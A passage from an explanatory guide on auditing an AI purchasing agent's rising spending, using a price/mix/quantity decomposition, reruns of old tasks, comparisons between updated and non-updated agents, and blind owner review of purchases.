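To narrow the search for a cause, the owner can calculate how much of the extra spending comes from higher prices, more purchases, or a different mix of products. The agent in this example buys a standard or a premium version of one product. The figures are monthly averages for the six months before and the six months after the estimated start of the change.

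| | Purchases before | Price before | Purchases after | Price after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard version | 80 | $35.00 | 75 | $35.20 |
| Premium version | 20 | $60.00 | 26 | $60.00 |
| Total spending | | $4,000 | | $4,200 |

The average purchase cost $40 before the change. The $200 increase splits as follows:

quantity effect = (101 − 100) × $40 = $40

mix effect = (75 × $35 + 26 × $60) − 101 × $40 = $145

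price effect = 75 × $0.20 + 26 × $0 = $15

Nearly three-quarters of the increase comes from buyers choosing the premium version more often. A chart that compared each price with the list price of the same item would have shown almost no change.

The split is exact arithmetic, but any of its parts could still be due to chance. If purchases arrive independently, the quantity effect has a standard error of about $230, so $40 is no evidence of more frequent buying. The mix effect has a standard error of about $60, so $145 is fairly strong evidence that the mix changed. The split doesn't show whether the owner requested better goods, the standard version was out of stock, the agent became more willing to pay for the premium one, or something else changed the mix.

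### Rerunning old tasks and comparing agents

If the owner has saved old requests and the listings the agent saw, they can separate these explanations by having the agent repeat those tasks without completing the purchases. If the agent chooses as it used to from the old listings but picks more expensive products from the new ones, the listings have changed, perhaps because sellers have adopted a new sales pitch. If it picks more expensive products from the old listings too, the agent has changed. If the old model is still available, running both models with both sets of instructions shows whether the update, the new instructions or the combination raised spending.

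One rerun of each task isn't enough, because the same agent can behave differently each time. With the run-to-run spread that Smékal measured, an 80% chance of detecting a 10% rise in running costs takes about 115 runs of each version on the same tasks, and a 5% rise takes about 440. Both versions also need to run at the same thinking effort. In Smékal's experiment, the most expensive task description cost 2.13 times as much as the cheapest at low effort, but only 1.61 times as much at maximum effort. Because shorter descriptions raised costs by 29.7%, the owner should also rule out a change in instructions before blaming the model.

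Agents that didn't receive an update provide another comparison. Earlier sections used peers to raise alarms, but here they help to measure the effect of one event:

effect of the update = rise among updated agents − rise among the others

If updated agents pay 5% more relative to a fixed price list and the others pay 3% more, the update accounts for about 2 points. With ten agents in each group and 100 purchases per agent before and after the update, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.6 points using the price list and 6 points using only the logarithms of the amounts paid. The comparison misleads if the owner updated the agents with the most demanding tasks first. Choosing at random which agents to update first avoids this.

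Even a proven change in how the agent chooses may be welcome, because the agent may now avoid unreliable sellers or give more weight to a delivery date the owner cares about. To find out, the owner can review a sample of purchases from before and after the change, comparing each with a cheaper alternative available at the time. The review is fairer if the owner doesn't know which option the agent bought or when. If the owner prefers the agent's choice as often for the later purchases as for the earlier ones, the owner may be getting something they value for the extra money. If the owner prefers the cheaper option more often for the later purchases, the agent's choices have moved away from what the owner wants.
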